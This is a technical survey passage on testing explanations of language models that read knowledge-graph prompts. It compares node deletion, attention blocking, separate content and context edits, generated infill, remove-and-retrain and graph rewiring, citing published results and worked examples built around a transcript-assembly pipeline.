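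A stronger version blocks attention to the token in every layer and head. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because deletion would shift the positions of later tokens and might change how the tokenizer splits the text. Blocking keeps the remaining tokens in their positions, but the model then works as if the prompt had a gap. That gap may itself be out of distribution, so blocking avoids only some of the problems of deletion.

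Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023), in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, ran both kinds of test on a graph network that estimates a vehicle's movement from laser scans. They removed whole classes of objects, such as poles, from the input graph, and separately zeroed the attention weights of those classes in the last layer. For single classes, accuracy changed more when the removed class had a larger effect on the distribution of attention. They take this as proof that attention weights indicate importance. It is reasonable evidence for this network, which uses the last layer's weights directly to calculate the movement, but a language model has no such direct step from attention weights to its answer.

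### Attention-based methods that beat random removal

Some current methods extract useful rankings from attention. Lan and colleagues take the largest weight that any head in a layer gives to a prompt token, then multiply these maxima across the layers. They set a small minimum value so that one weak layer doesn't reduce the product to almost zero. A token ranks highly only if most layers have at least one head that attends to it strongly.

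The test of the method used Llama 3.1 8B and 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a passage. One run blocked the passage's tokens step by step starting with those ranked least important, and a second run started with those ranked most important. Both runs measured how similar the new answer remained to the original. The score is the first run's similarity minus the second's, so a random ranking should score about zero.

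| Method | How it ranks tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | −0.006 |
| AtMan | Changes attention to each token and measures the effect | 0.055 |
| Attention Rollout | Multiplies whole tables of attention weights across layers | 0.082 |
| Lan and colleagues | Multiplies the largest weight in each layer | 0.315 |
| AttnLRP | Passes relevance back from the output to the input | 0.323 |

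All four methods beat random ranking, and Lan and colleagues' method nearly matches AttnLRP while using less memory and time. Their method and Attention Rollout both use only attention weights, but Attention Rollout scores about a quarter as much as theirs, so the difference must come from how the two methods combine the weights.

Lan and colleagues also measured how well each ranking puts the words of the correct answer above the other words in the passage, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1. Their method, which takes the maximum over heads, scored 0.601, and random ranking scored 0.113. When they changed only how the heads were combined, the score fell to 0.570 with the average and 0.443 with the minimum. These scores are somewhat inflated, because each question was scored at whichever step of the answer gave the best result.

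The task suits attention because the model can copy the answer from the passage. The ranking also covers only the passage, so it excludes the start-of-text marker and the instructions. On a knowledge graph, the same method might be good at finding the names the model copies into its answer but worse at finding the edges that determine their order.

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) tests this on text classifiers based on BERT, masking between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention weights. On short film reviews, the probability of the original label fell by an average of 0.348 when the highest-weighted tokens were masked first and 0.184 when the lowest-weighted were masked first. An uninformative ranking would give about the same drop in both directions. The gap ranged from 0.164 to 0.226 across five datasets, so plain attention weights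 contain information about token importance in these models.

Multiplying the weights by their gradients and tracing the result through the layers increased the gap on short reviews to 0.290. This agrees with Serrano and Smith's finding that gradients improve the ranking. Azarkhalili and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that methods based only on attention consistently did worse than those based on gradients. On long film reviews, for example, Attention Rollout lowered the probability by 0.354, more than any of the three gradient methods they name. Their own method doesn't work on models that generate text from left to right, because importance would accumulate on the later tokens.

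These results, together with Basu and Chakraborty's tests, in which attention usually did better than random sets, are strong evidence against the claim that attention weights are uninformative in general.

### What high-attention removal tests

High-attention removal tests one scoring rule. If the answer barely changes, the rule may have averaged away the few heads that mattered, or selected nodes for their position in the list. A large change may mean that the rule selected the facts the model relied on, or that it removed an attention sink. Wang, Chen and Kabir's Jaccard similarity of 0.14 likewise applies to their way of scoring nodes, and another rule might have removed different tools.

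Before looking at any edited outputs, an investigator should therefore choose the layers and heads, the positions that attention comes from, the treatment of long names, sinks and delimiters, and the method of removal. Otherwise, the investigator can easily find a rule that seems to work. One uninformative rule has a 1/9 chance of changing the answer more than any of the eight random masks, but if the investigator tries five unrelated ones, the chance that at least one does is 5/13, or 38%.

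Trying several scoring rules is still useful if the investigator reports them all. If the rules select mostly the same nodes, the result depends less on the details of the scoring, and a failure is stronger evidence that attention is a poor guide to that model and task.

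## Why does removing a high-attention node mix its content with its context?

When Wang and colleagues removed high-attention nodes in the transcript pipeline, they could not tell whether the answer changed because the nodes were missing or because their context was broken. They would have had the same difficulty even if attention matched importance perfectly, because deleting a node changes the prompt in several ways at once but produces only one score.

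### What one deletion changes

As a plain list of triples, the simplified pipeline takes up nine lines. Deleting Scallop has five consequences:

1. The name "Scallop" goes, along with any type or description attached to it.
2. The two triples that contain the name go as well. The prompt no longer says that the sorted alignments are an input to anything, or that the transcripts are an output of anything.
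3. Every path through Scallop breaks. Six nodes remain before the gap and three after it, so 18 of the 36 pairs of remaining nodes lose the path between them.
4. Each neighbour loses an edge and a mention. If the investigator deletes Gffcompare instead, the evaluation node loses its only edge and drops out of the list too, although nobody chose to remove it.
5. The text becomes shorter, and everything after the gap moves up.

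Only the first of these concerns node content.

The number of paths a deletion breaks depends on the node's position in the chain. Deleting the $k$-th of ten nodes separates $(k-1)(10-k)$ pairs of remaining nodes, so deleting the node at either end separates none.

| Deleted node | Place in the chain | Pairs that lose their path |
|---|---|---|
| NCBI database | 1 | 0 |
| Hisat2 | 3 | 14 |
| Samtools | 5 | 20 |
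| Scallop | 7 | 18 |
| Gffcompare | 9 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 10 | 0 |

Each of the four tools has two edges, so a random mask can remove a node of the same type and degree as Scallop and still break fewer than half as many paths.

The shift in the text can matter too. Many language models, including the Llama family, encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, derive how this weakens the match between two tokens that are $\delta$ positions apart. Relative to the score without any rotation, the expected score before the weights are normalized is about

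$$r(\delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln \delta + 0.577}{\ln b}$$

where $b$ is a constant that sets the range of rotation speeds. With $b = 10{,}000$, a gap of 50 tokens gives 0.51 and a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.61. Deleting 30 tokens between two names therefore raises their expected score by about a fifth.

Deleting text shortens the distance only between tokens on opposite sides of it. Deleting Scallop's two lines removes the path in the graph between the sorted alignments and the transcripts, but moves their names closer together in the prompt. The model may then connect them more strongly.

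The formula assumes that the match between two tokens is spread evenly over all the rotation speeds, which may not hold for a particular attention head. But Loveland and colleagues measured attention in three kinds of artificial graph and found that it fell sharply as neighbouring nodes moved apart in the text. When they adjusted a model to favour neighbours in the graph, it classified nodes up to 5.0% better on real datasets. The distance between neighbours in the text therefore seems to affect the model's answers as well as its attention weights.

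### Removing hubs

If attention tends to select well-connected nodes, removing high-attention nodes will damage the structure more than removing the same number of nodes at random. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) measured how large this difference can be in two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had few links and a small number, called hubs, had very many.

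In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average shortest path between nodes unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network with more evenly distributed links, removing the most-linked nodes had about the same effect as removing nodes at random.

Real networks were also vulnerable to losing their best-connected nodes. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5% did not change the average path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network broke apart once about the best-connected 3% of nodes were gone, and a sample of the web broke apart at 6.7%. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper, and a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, gives the same two thresholds.

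In a smaller scale-free network of 130 nodes, which is closer to the size of a prompt, the five best-connected nodes and their direct neighbours made up more than 60% of the network, compared with 27% in a network of the same size with evenly spread links. Deleting those five nodes would remove edges from most of the graph, regardless of their labels.

Albert and colleagues measured paths, but a language model may not need the paths that break. Hubs are also an unlikely explanation for the results on the transcript pipeline, since no node in its simplified form has more than two edges. They are a greater concern in graphs retrieved from a large database, where one disease or person may have dozens of edges.

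### Does attention favour well-connected nodes?

Ranking nodes by total attention weight automatically favours hubs, because a list of triples repeats a node's name for each of its edges. Averaging attention over mentions removes this advantage, so any remaining bias towards hubs would have to come from the model.

The evidence for this preference is mixed. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, attention from the surrounding text peaked at structurally significant nodes, but attention between nodes did not. Repeated names could not have caused those peaks, because each node was a single embedding.

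In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied graphs written as lists of edges. In some middle-layer heads of models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, tokens attended mostly to earlier tokens in edges with the same source node. These heads seem to follow the graph, but the prompt listed all the edges from each source together, so part of the pattern may be a preference for nearby text. The attention sink also took up much of the weight.

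Neither study reports a correlation between a node's degree and the attention it receives in a written-out graph, so the idea that high-attention removal selects hubs is plausible but unproven. An investigator can check this for a given prompt by correlating degree with attention before removing any nodes.

### A token's vector contains other tokens

Attention also mixes content with context inside the model, before anyone edits the prompt, because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors from several tokens. If "transcripts" attends to "Scallop" earlier in the same line with a weight of 0.2, the head's output for "transcripts" includes a fifth of the value vector for "Scallop", and later layers use that mixture.

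A high attention weight on "transcripts" in a later layer may therefore reflect information about Scallop contained in that token's vector. Deleting "transcripts" removes some of that information along with the word. Deleting "Scallop" changes the vectors of all later tokens that took in information from it, including tokens in lines the investigator did not edit.

Liu and colleagues divide the sum into the attention sink, the tokens that share a source node, and a small remainder that they ignore. Then a sink with weight $\lambda$ shrinks the distance between two nodes' vectors to $1-\lambda$ times its value without the sink, so a weight of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the distance. They report that moving some of the sink's weight to the other tokens improved results on graph tasks, which suggests that the models use information that tokens gather from their neighbours.

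Each layer adds the head's output to the token's existing vector. The formula omits this step, so a token keeps more of its own content than the formula implies. The amount of mixing probably varies a lot between layers, which makes it hard to say how much of an attention weight is due to the node itself.

### Separating content from context

Testing a node's content and context separately requires three edits: blanking its label but keeping its edges, cutting its edges but keeping its label, and doing both.

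A plain list of triples cannot express the second edit. A node appears in such a list only as part of an edge, so once its edges are gone, its name is gone too, and the edit is the same as deleting the whole node. The prompt needs a separate list of nodes, and giving each node a number keeps its name out of the edge list:

- n6: sorted alignments (file)
- n7: Scallop (tool)
- n8: transcripts (file)
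- n6 → *input* → n7
- n7 → *output* → n8

Blanking Scallop's label now changes one line, and cutting its edges removes two others. The unedited prompt must use the same format, or the format change could account for part of the difference.

Let $S(c,e)$ be the average similarity to the original answer, where $c$ is 1 if the label is present and $e$ is 1 if the edges are present. The three effects are

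$$\text{content} = S(1,1) - S(0,1)$$

$$\text{context} = S(1,1) - S(1,0)$$

$$\text{interaction} = S(0,1) + S(1,0) - S(1,1) - S(0,0)$$

and they add up to the total effect, $S(1,1) - S(0,0)$. The interaction is the part of the loss that appears only when both the label and the edges are missing. It is large and positive if the model can do without either one but not without both, for instance because it can guess an assembler's name from the files on either side.

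Two invented nodes show what a single deletion would miss:

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, unedited prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity, label blanked | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Similarity, edges cut | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Similarity, both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Content effect | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Context effect | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Interaction | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Total effect | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Deleting either node lowers the similarity by 0.60, so whole-node removal ranks them as equally important, even though the model hardly uses Node B's name. An engineer trying to prevent wrong answers should check Node B's connections, and both the entry and the connections of Node A.

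Even when the content effect is separated from context, it may reflect only copying from the prompt. If the answer lists four tools, losing one copied name lowers Jaccard similarity from 1.00 to 0.75, and this drop of 0.25 is Node A's entire content effect. Scoring only the other three tools would avoid this problem.

The effects also depend on what has already been removed. For Node A, blanking the label causes a drop of 0.25 with the edges in place and 0.30 after they are removed. The 0.05 difference is the interaction between the label and the edges, so reports should state whether the content effect was measured with or without the edges.

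Small interactions take many runs to measure because the formula combines four averages, each with its own error. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, ten runs per condition give the interaction a standard error of 0.063, which is larger than Node A's interaction of 0.05. A hundred runs per condition reduce the standard error to 0.02.

Every edge also belongs to two nodes, so cutting Scallop's edges removes one edge from the sorted alignments node and another from the transcripts node. The context effects of neighbouring nodes therefore overlap, and an investigator can't add them up across the graph.

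### A precedent in graph networks

Researchers have already tested edges separately in graph neural networks, which pass messages between nodes along the edges. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, keep every node and replace the messages on selected edges with a learned filler:

$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

Here $m$ is the original message, $b$ is the filler, and $z$ is 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a removed one. The method uses a filler because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when a node has few. Dropping an edge would then change the output even if its message didn't matter. A language model reads text instead of receiving messages, but a node with far fewer edges than usual may be unfamiliar to it too.

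Choosing the edges separately for each graph can also miss relevant ones. In an artificial task, a network had to decide whether a graph had more edges of one colour than of another. A search for the smallest set of edges that preserved the answer kept a single edge of the winning colour. Every edge it kept was relevant, but it found only 16.7% of the relevant edges. A rule learned from many graphs found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it chose were relevant. A network may therefore use an edge even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

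The size of the context effect depends on the task. When *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts, and Why?* (2023) rewired the neighbourhoods of nodes that carry text, accuracy fell by an average of 0.25% for language models and 5.55% for graph networks. On such a task, whole-node removal would mostly measure content. But when Guan and colleagues shuffled direct and more distant neighbours in one of their datasets, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 62.9%. A pipeline is probably closer to the second case, because its edges determine the order of the tools.

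### Nodes, edges and sub-paths in KGRAG-Ex

KGRAG-Ex, the medical question-answering system built by Balanos and colleagues, nearly makes some of these edits separately. Removing a node leaves the surrounding relations in the text, so it mainly tests the node's content. Removing an edge leaves the two nodes' names side by side, so it only partly removes the connection. Removing a sub-path deletes a whole triple.

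For each question, they compared how often the three kinds of removal changed the answer:

| Dataset | Questions | Nodes | Edges | Sub-paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The counts in each row add up to the number of questions, so they appear to show which kind of removal had the most influence on each question. Removing a sub-path had the most influence on 45% of the MedMCQA questions and 62% of the MMLU questions. Balanos and colleagues expected this because removing a sub-path takes out the most information. Nodes and edges rank in a different order on the two datasets, but their counts on MMLU are only 6 and 8, so the difference could easily be chance.

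The table can't show an interaction, because the three edits remove different amounts of text and none of them keeps a node's name while isolating the node from its neighbours. The table also omits the number of questions where no removal changed the answer.

They also compared a node's influence with its degree. The nodes that changed the answer tended to have either the highest or the lowest degree in the retrieved path, which they attribute to both hubs and rare, specific entities guiding the model. A simpler explanation is the scale they used. They ranked the nodes in each path by degree from 0 to 1, so the ranks in a path of three nodes, like the one in their example, are 0, 0.5 and 1. Two thirds of the nodes in such a path are at an extreme, whether or not they influence the answer.

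This would not explain their finding that removals near the start of a path changed the answer more often than removals near the end. Both ends of the path normally come from the question, so the difference may reflect the order of the text.

### XGRAG's results for nodes, edges and synonyms

Li and colleagues tested three edits in XGRAG, which explains the answers a language model gives from a retrieved graph. They removed whole nodes, removed single edges, and used synonym injection, which renames a node but keeps its edges.

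The table compares each edit's importance scores with a reference set of relevant components. F1 measures how well the components marked important match that set. The other columns show how much the tops of the two rankings overlap, and the last row gives the average overlap for a random ranking. The results are for one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", and one model.

| Edit | F1 | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
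|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node removal | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Edge removal | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Synonym | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Random ranking | not applicable | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Li and colleagues conclude that node removal produces the strongest causal signal because it removes the most information. But the extra information is the node's edges, so the result still mixes the node's content with its context. Edge removal did no better than chance at 30% and worse at 50%, while synonym substitution did slightly better than node removal at 50%.

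Node removal had a much smaller advantage when averaged over all the stories and question types, with an F1 of 0.62 for nodes and 0.52 for edges. The model in the table also had the highest node-removal score of the five models tested on this story. The other four scored between 0.44 and 0.62.

The reference set mainly determines whether these scores support a causal conclusion. A component counts as relevant if its text is similar enough to the model's answer. Removing a node and checking whether the answer changes is a causal test, but F1 measures how well the results agree with textual similarity. If a node's name appears in the answer, its text is likely to be similar to the answer, and removing it is likely to change the answer because the model can no longer copy the name. If the method found a node that the model needed but did not mention, that node would count as an error.

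The two measures rank nodes differently in one of their examples. Asked what material Della's gift to Jim is made of in "The Gift of the Magi", the model answers "Gold watch". This is wrong, because Jim already owns the watch and Della buys him a platinum chain for it. The node most relevant to the question was "Gold Watch", but removing "Della" changed the answer more. Removing the "Della" node also removes all its relations, so the example can't show whether the answer changed because of the missing name or the missing facts attached to it.

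Li and colleagues acknowledge that textual similarity may introduce biases, and they suggest human annotation as a better reference.

### The correlation with centrality

Li and colleagues also report that their importance scores correlate strongly with node centrality, especially degree. They interpret this as evidence that the method captures the graph's structure. However, they summarize only the statistically significant correlations, and in a small graph only a strong correlation can be significant. With ten nodes, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% threshold, and they class anything from 0.6 upwards as strong. Every significant result from a ten-node graph would therefore count as strong, even if it arose by chance.

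The graph in the Della example has 21 nodes, so a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.43 to be significant. Significant correlations at that size can be moderate or strong by the paper's definition, but practically never weak. The paper's categories also ignore sign, so a negative correlation would be grouped with a positive one of equal size. Publishing all the correlations with their signs would show how common the relationship is.

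Even a real positive correlation between a node's degree and its score would be ambiguous. Removing a node with more edges deletes more triples, so well-connected nodes should score higher even if the model treats every triple alike. A better test would keep the edges in place and correlate degree with the effect of removing the node's content alone. If the correlation disappeared, the lost triples would explain the original correlation.

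### When whole-node removal is the right test

Investigators often want to know what the model loses without an entity, and they can measure this directly by removing the whole node. If a retrieval system fails to find Scallop, or a curator deletes its record from the database, the prompt lacks both its name and its relations. In both cases, the total effect of 0.60 is the relevant figure, and separating it into content and context would not make it more accurate.

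Removing a whole node also leaves a graph that could plausibly exist, whereas removing only the name leaves a nameless tool with an input and an output, which is unusual in a database. Whole-node removal needs one edited prompt per node instead of three. However, any conclusion must then be about the entity with all its relations. A large total effect can fairly be read as showing that the model relied on Scallop's entry in the graph, but not that it relied on the word "Scallop".

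### Random and learned masks

Random node masks have the same confound as high-attention removal, because they also delete the selected nodes' edges. Comparing the two is still valid for total effects, but it can't show that the difference comes from the nodes' content.

Although the learned mask gives nodes and edges separate weights, its loss function links them. When both types of node count equally and the mask removes only one endpoint of an input edge, the smooth term is the same whether the edge stays or goes. The structure term, however, adds 2 to the loss if the edge stays. When the mask removes both endpoints, the smooth term is lower if it removes the edge as well. The trained mask will therefore tend to remove a node together with its edges.

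The preprint's two random edge masks come closest to testing context alone, because they remove edges but leave the nodes in the graph. For the fine-tuned model, one edge mask lowered Jaccard similarity to 0.20 and the other to 0.50, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for the three random node masks. Removing connections may therefore be enough to change this model's answer substantially. But each mask has only one answer, the node and edge masks may remove different numbers of edges, and a node that lost all its edges may have dropped out of the prompt.

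## Does replacing content instead of deleting it give a better test?

Blanking a node's label or cutting its edges still leaves a gap in the graph. An investigator can instead fill the gap with other text, hide the original text from the model without removing it, or train a model on inputs with gaps. These methods avoid some of the damage that deletion does to a prompt, but each adds its own error, so replacement is most useful as a second test alongside deletion.

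| Method | What it holds fixed | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The wording of everything else | Broken sentences, and later text moves up |
| Mask token or neutral label | The position of the gap | The model may never have learned what the marker means |
| Blocked attention | The text and all positions | The model computes with a gap it never met in training |
| Text borrowed from other examples | The approximate length, with real words | The borrowed words have a meaning of their own |
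| Generated infill | The remaining words, in fluent text | The generator's own idea of what matters affects the result |
| Retraining or fine-tuning on masked inputs | The edit itself | The test measures a different model |

### Which edits look unfamiliar to a model

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared several of these edits on short film reviews. They edited an explanation's highest-ranked words and counted the result as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it did to 99% of the original reviews. They tested two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned to classify the reviews and one trained to follow instructions. The ranges below cover three explanation methods.

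| Edit | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated infill | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Marker for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

For the instruction model, a mask token was worse than deletion, and only generated text looked reasonably normal. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that the fine-tuned model is resilient to all of the edits, but they also cite research showing that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text. So the low figures may mean that the model's probabilities no longer reflect the damage, which could still affect its answers.

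They generated the infill with an editor, a second language model they trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. To test an explanation, they masked the 10% of words it ranked highest and used the editor to fill the gaps with words meant to change the first model's prediction. If the prediction stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. With a better explanation, the prediction should change after fewer words are masked.

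With the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, a ranking by gradient size needed 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, needed 44.1%, hardly better than random. With the instruction model, the best method needed 40.8% and random 44.8%, and on news topics no method consistently beat random selection. More natural text therefore didn't make the weaker explanations much better than random.

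### When the choice of filler matters little

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) tested whether the masking method affects which explanation method scores best. The test kept the top-ranked words of a sentence and removed the rest, either by blocking attention to them or by replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary. For Mistral 7B, the scores barely differed. For GPT-2, they were slightly worse with random tokens, but the relative performance of the seven explanation methods stayed the same.

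Someone who only wants to know which method is best on average may therefore not need to worry much about the filler. However, blocked attention and random words both produce strange inputs, so their agreement doesn't show that either result is right. For the instruction model, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that rankings of methods agreed well between their editors but poorly between the other kinds of replacement. They compared rankings within each review, which noise affects more than it affects Amara and colleagues' averages over hundreds or thousands of sentences. Individual results can also change a lot even when averages do not. When Basu and Chakraborty switched from deletion to infill, one win rate fell by more than 40 points.

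### LIME-LLM and generated infill

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) replaces LIME's random deletions with generated text. The method chooses which words to mask, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes one new version of the text, keeping every unmasked word unchanged. Each explanation uses 20 versions, half meant to preserve the classifier's original label and half meant to push it towards a different one. As in LIME, a linear model then scores each word.

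They tested the method on 50 film reviews, 50 hateful or offensive posts, and 50 ungrammatical sentences. The classifiers were versions of BERT. The score is the chance that a word people marked as important ranks above a word they didn't mark, so a random ranking should score about 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
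| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report improvements over LIME of 34% to 135%. The largest is misleading because LIME's score of 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences is far below chance. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on those sentences and 0.664 on offensive posts, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Mihaila and colleagues blame LIME's failure on broken text, but meaningless text should push the score towards 0.5, not well below it. The test may have mishandled the sign of LIME's weights. The gain on film reviews doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence for the method.

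Agreement with people doesn't measure faithfulness either. If BERT relied on a word that people considered irrelevant, an explanation that correctly ranked it first would lose points.

The generator may even help produce that agreement. To change the label, LIME-LLM preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and prompts Claude to replace them with words that suit another label. If the classifier's prediction then changes, the linear model attributes the change to the masked words. Replacing other words under the same instruction might have had the same effect.

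D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, tested for this kind of error. They represented each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, removed part of the graph, and had a generator rebuild the video's features from what was left. They ran six existing anomaly detectors on the rebuilt features. Removing the chains that led to outcomes changed the detectors' scores far more than removing the same number of random nodes, although both edits altered the features by about the same amount.

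However, when they trained the generator to make the edited versions differ, the detectors' scores followed the size of the alteration instead of the content removed. They therefore trained their main generator only to reconstruct the original features. This doesn't remove the problem completely, because they also trained the component that summarizes the graph to respond strongly when the outcome chains disappear. Without that training, targeted and random removals had indistinguishable effects, so part of the contrast between them may still come from the method.

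Free paraphrase adds another difficulty, since a change of wording can affect a model even when the meaning stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model's choice from B to A. Even when a change to the prompt's template left the answer the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects that groups of words jointly had on the output changed substantially. This supports LIME-LLM's rule of keeping every unmasked word. A generator in the transcript pipeline should likewise rewrite only the missing node.

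### Retraining after removal

An investigator can train a model on edited inputs instead of making those inputs look normal. This approach comes from ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For each image in a dataset, an explanation method ranks the pixels, and the investigator replaces the top share with a constant value. The investigator then trains a new network on the altered images. If its accuracy falls, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones could not supply. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and share of pixels.

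Retraining greatly reduces the mismatch between training and test images. But as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR then evaluates a series of new networks, so its scores are better evidence about which features of the dataset are informative than about which ones a particular network uses. Suppose the original network relies on a hospital's logo to classify X-rays. With the logo removed, a new network may learn to use the lungs and do just as well. ROAR would then score the logo as unimportant, even though the original network depended on it.

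Hooker and colleagues recognized a related limit. If several features contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal an image's class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that found this was enough to affect the result. Similarly, if a mask always removed the assembler from a set of pipelines, a retrained model could learn that a missing step means an assembler. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a bias towards explanations that spread importance over blurry areas.

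Retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight explanation methods at five levels of removal, three times each. That required 120 training runs, so the study used a dataset of small images instead of the much larger ImageNet.

Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, adapted the approach to graphs. They trained new networks on only the edges that an explanation ranked highest, then tested them on complete graphs. They argue that good performance shows the selected edges contained enough to learn the task, while poor performance is inconclusive because the training itself may have failed. Across five datasets, the well-known explanation method GNNExplainer did no better than a random ranking of edges.

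They also found that leftover nodes can hide the effect of removing edges. On molecule and protein datasets, networks stayed accurate with very few edges because the isolated nodes still had informative features. A pipeline prompt has the same weakness when its edges are removed but its tools' names remain, since the model can still list the names.

### Training on masks before the test

The objection to ROAR doesn't apply if the model people use has itself been trained to handle masks. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for each task on both complete and partly masked texts. Its performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test no longer identified masked inputs as out-of-distribution. An investigator can then mask tokens in the input without training another model.

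This works only if the developer plans for it in advance. RoBERTa also had an advantage because its original training already used mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the idea to the initial training of its model, Steerling-8B. Its developers report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Masks are still unfamiliar to an existing autoregressive model such as the one in the transcript example.

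Zheng and colleagues offer a compromise for existing models. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and use that copy to test every explanation method. The random masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal its choices in the way that ROAR's holes can. Hase and colleagues used a similar kind of training, but Zheng and colleagues also limit how much the test removes. If fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of an input with $n$ elements, and the explanation marks $s$ elements, the test removes a random share

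$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

of the marked elements, where $\alpha_0$ is the share the investigator would otherwise remove. Take a text of 100 tokens, a limit of 10%, and an explanation that marks 40 tokens. An investigator who planned to remove half of the marked tokens would have to remove only a quarter, or 10 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding more and more random errors to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. With ordinary removal, completely random explanations sometimes scored better than accurate ones.

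The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the original, though probably closer to it than a network trained from scratch. The limit on removal also causes problems when elements are redundant. If either of two nodes is enough for the answer, an explanation that marks both is correct, but it will score zero on a test that removes only one at a time, because the answer will never change.

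### Swaps and rewiring in a graph

A knowledge graph allows replacements that text alone doesn't, because the investigator can change either a node's content or its connections and leave the other unchanged.

A type-preserving swap replaces a node's name with another of the same type. For example, an investigator might replace Scallop with VEP, a tool from a different kind of pipeline that deals with genetic variants. The graph keeps its four tools and all its edges, but it now contains a false statement because VEP doesn't assemble transcripts, and the model may react to the contradiction. Replacing Scallop with StringTie avoids this problem, but only tests whether the model distinguishes between two assemblers.

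Swapping two names within the graph adds no new words. If Samtools and Scallop trade places, a model that follows the graph should answer Hisat2, Scallop, Samtools, Gffcompare, while one that answers from memory should keep the original order. Jaccard similarity can't distinguish these answers because it ignores order.

Degree-preserving rewiring does the opposite. It changes the connections but keeps each node's name and its number of incoming and outgoing edges. The usual method replaces two edges of the same type, $a \to b$ and $c \to d$, with $a \to d$ and $c \to b$. In a single chain, this always creates a loop. For example, swapping the inputs of Samtools and Scallop would send the unsorted alignments directly to Scallop and feed Samtools its own output.

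Rotating three edges avoids the loop. The investigator can connect the reads to Samtools, the sorted alignments to Hisat2, and the unsorted alignments to Scallop:

- Original: reads → Hisat2 → alignments → Samtools → sorted alignments → Scallop
- Rewired: reads → Samtools → sorted alignments → Hisat2 → alignments → Scallop

The prompt still has the same length and contains every name the same number of times. If the model moves Samtools to the front of its answer, it must be using the edges or the order of the lines. Shuffling the lines would separate these two explanations. The rewired pipeline makes no biological sense, so a model that keeps the original order may have detected the error rather than ignored the edges.

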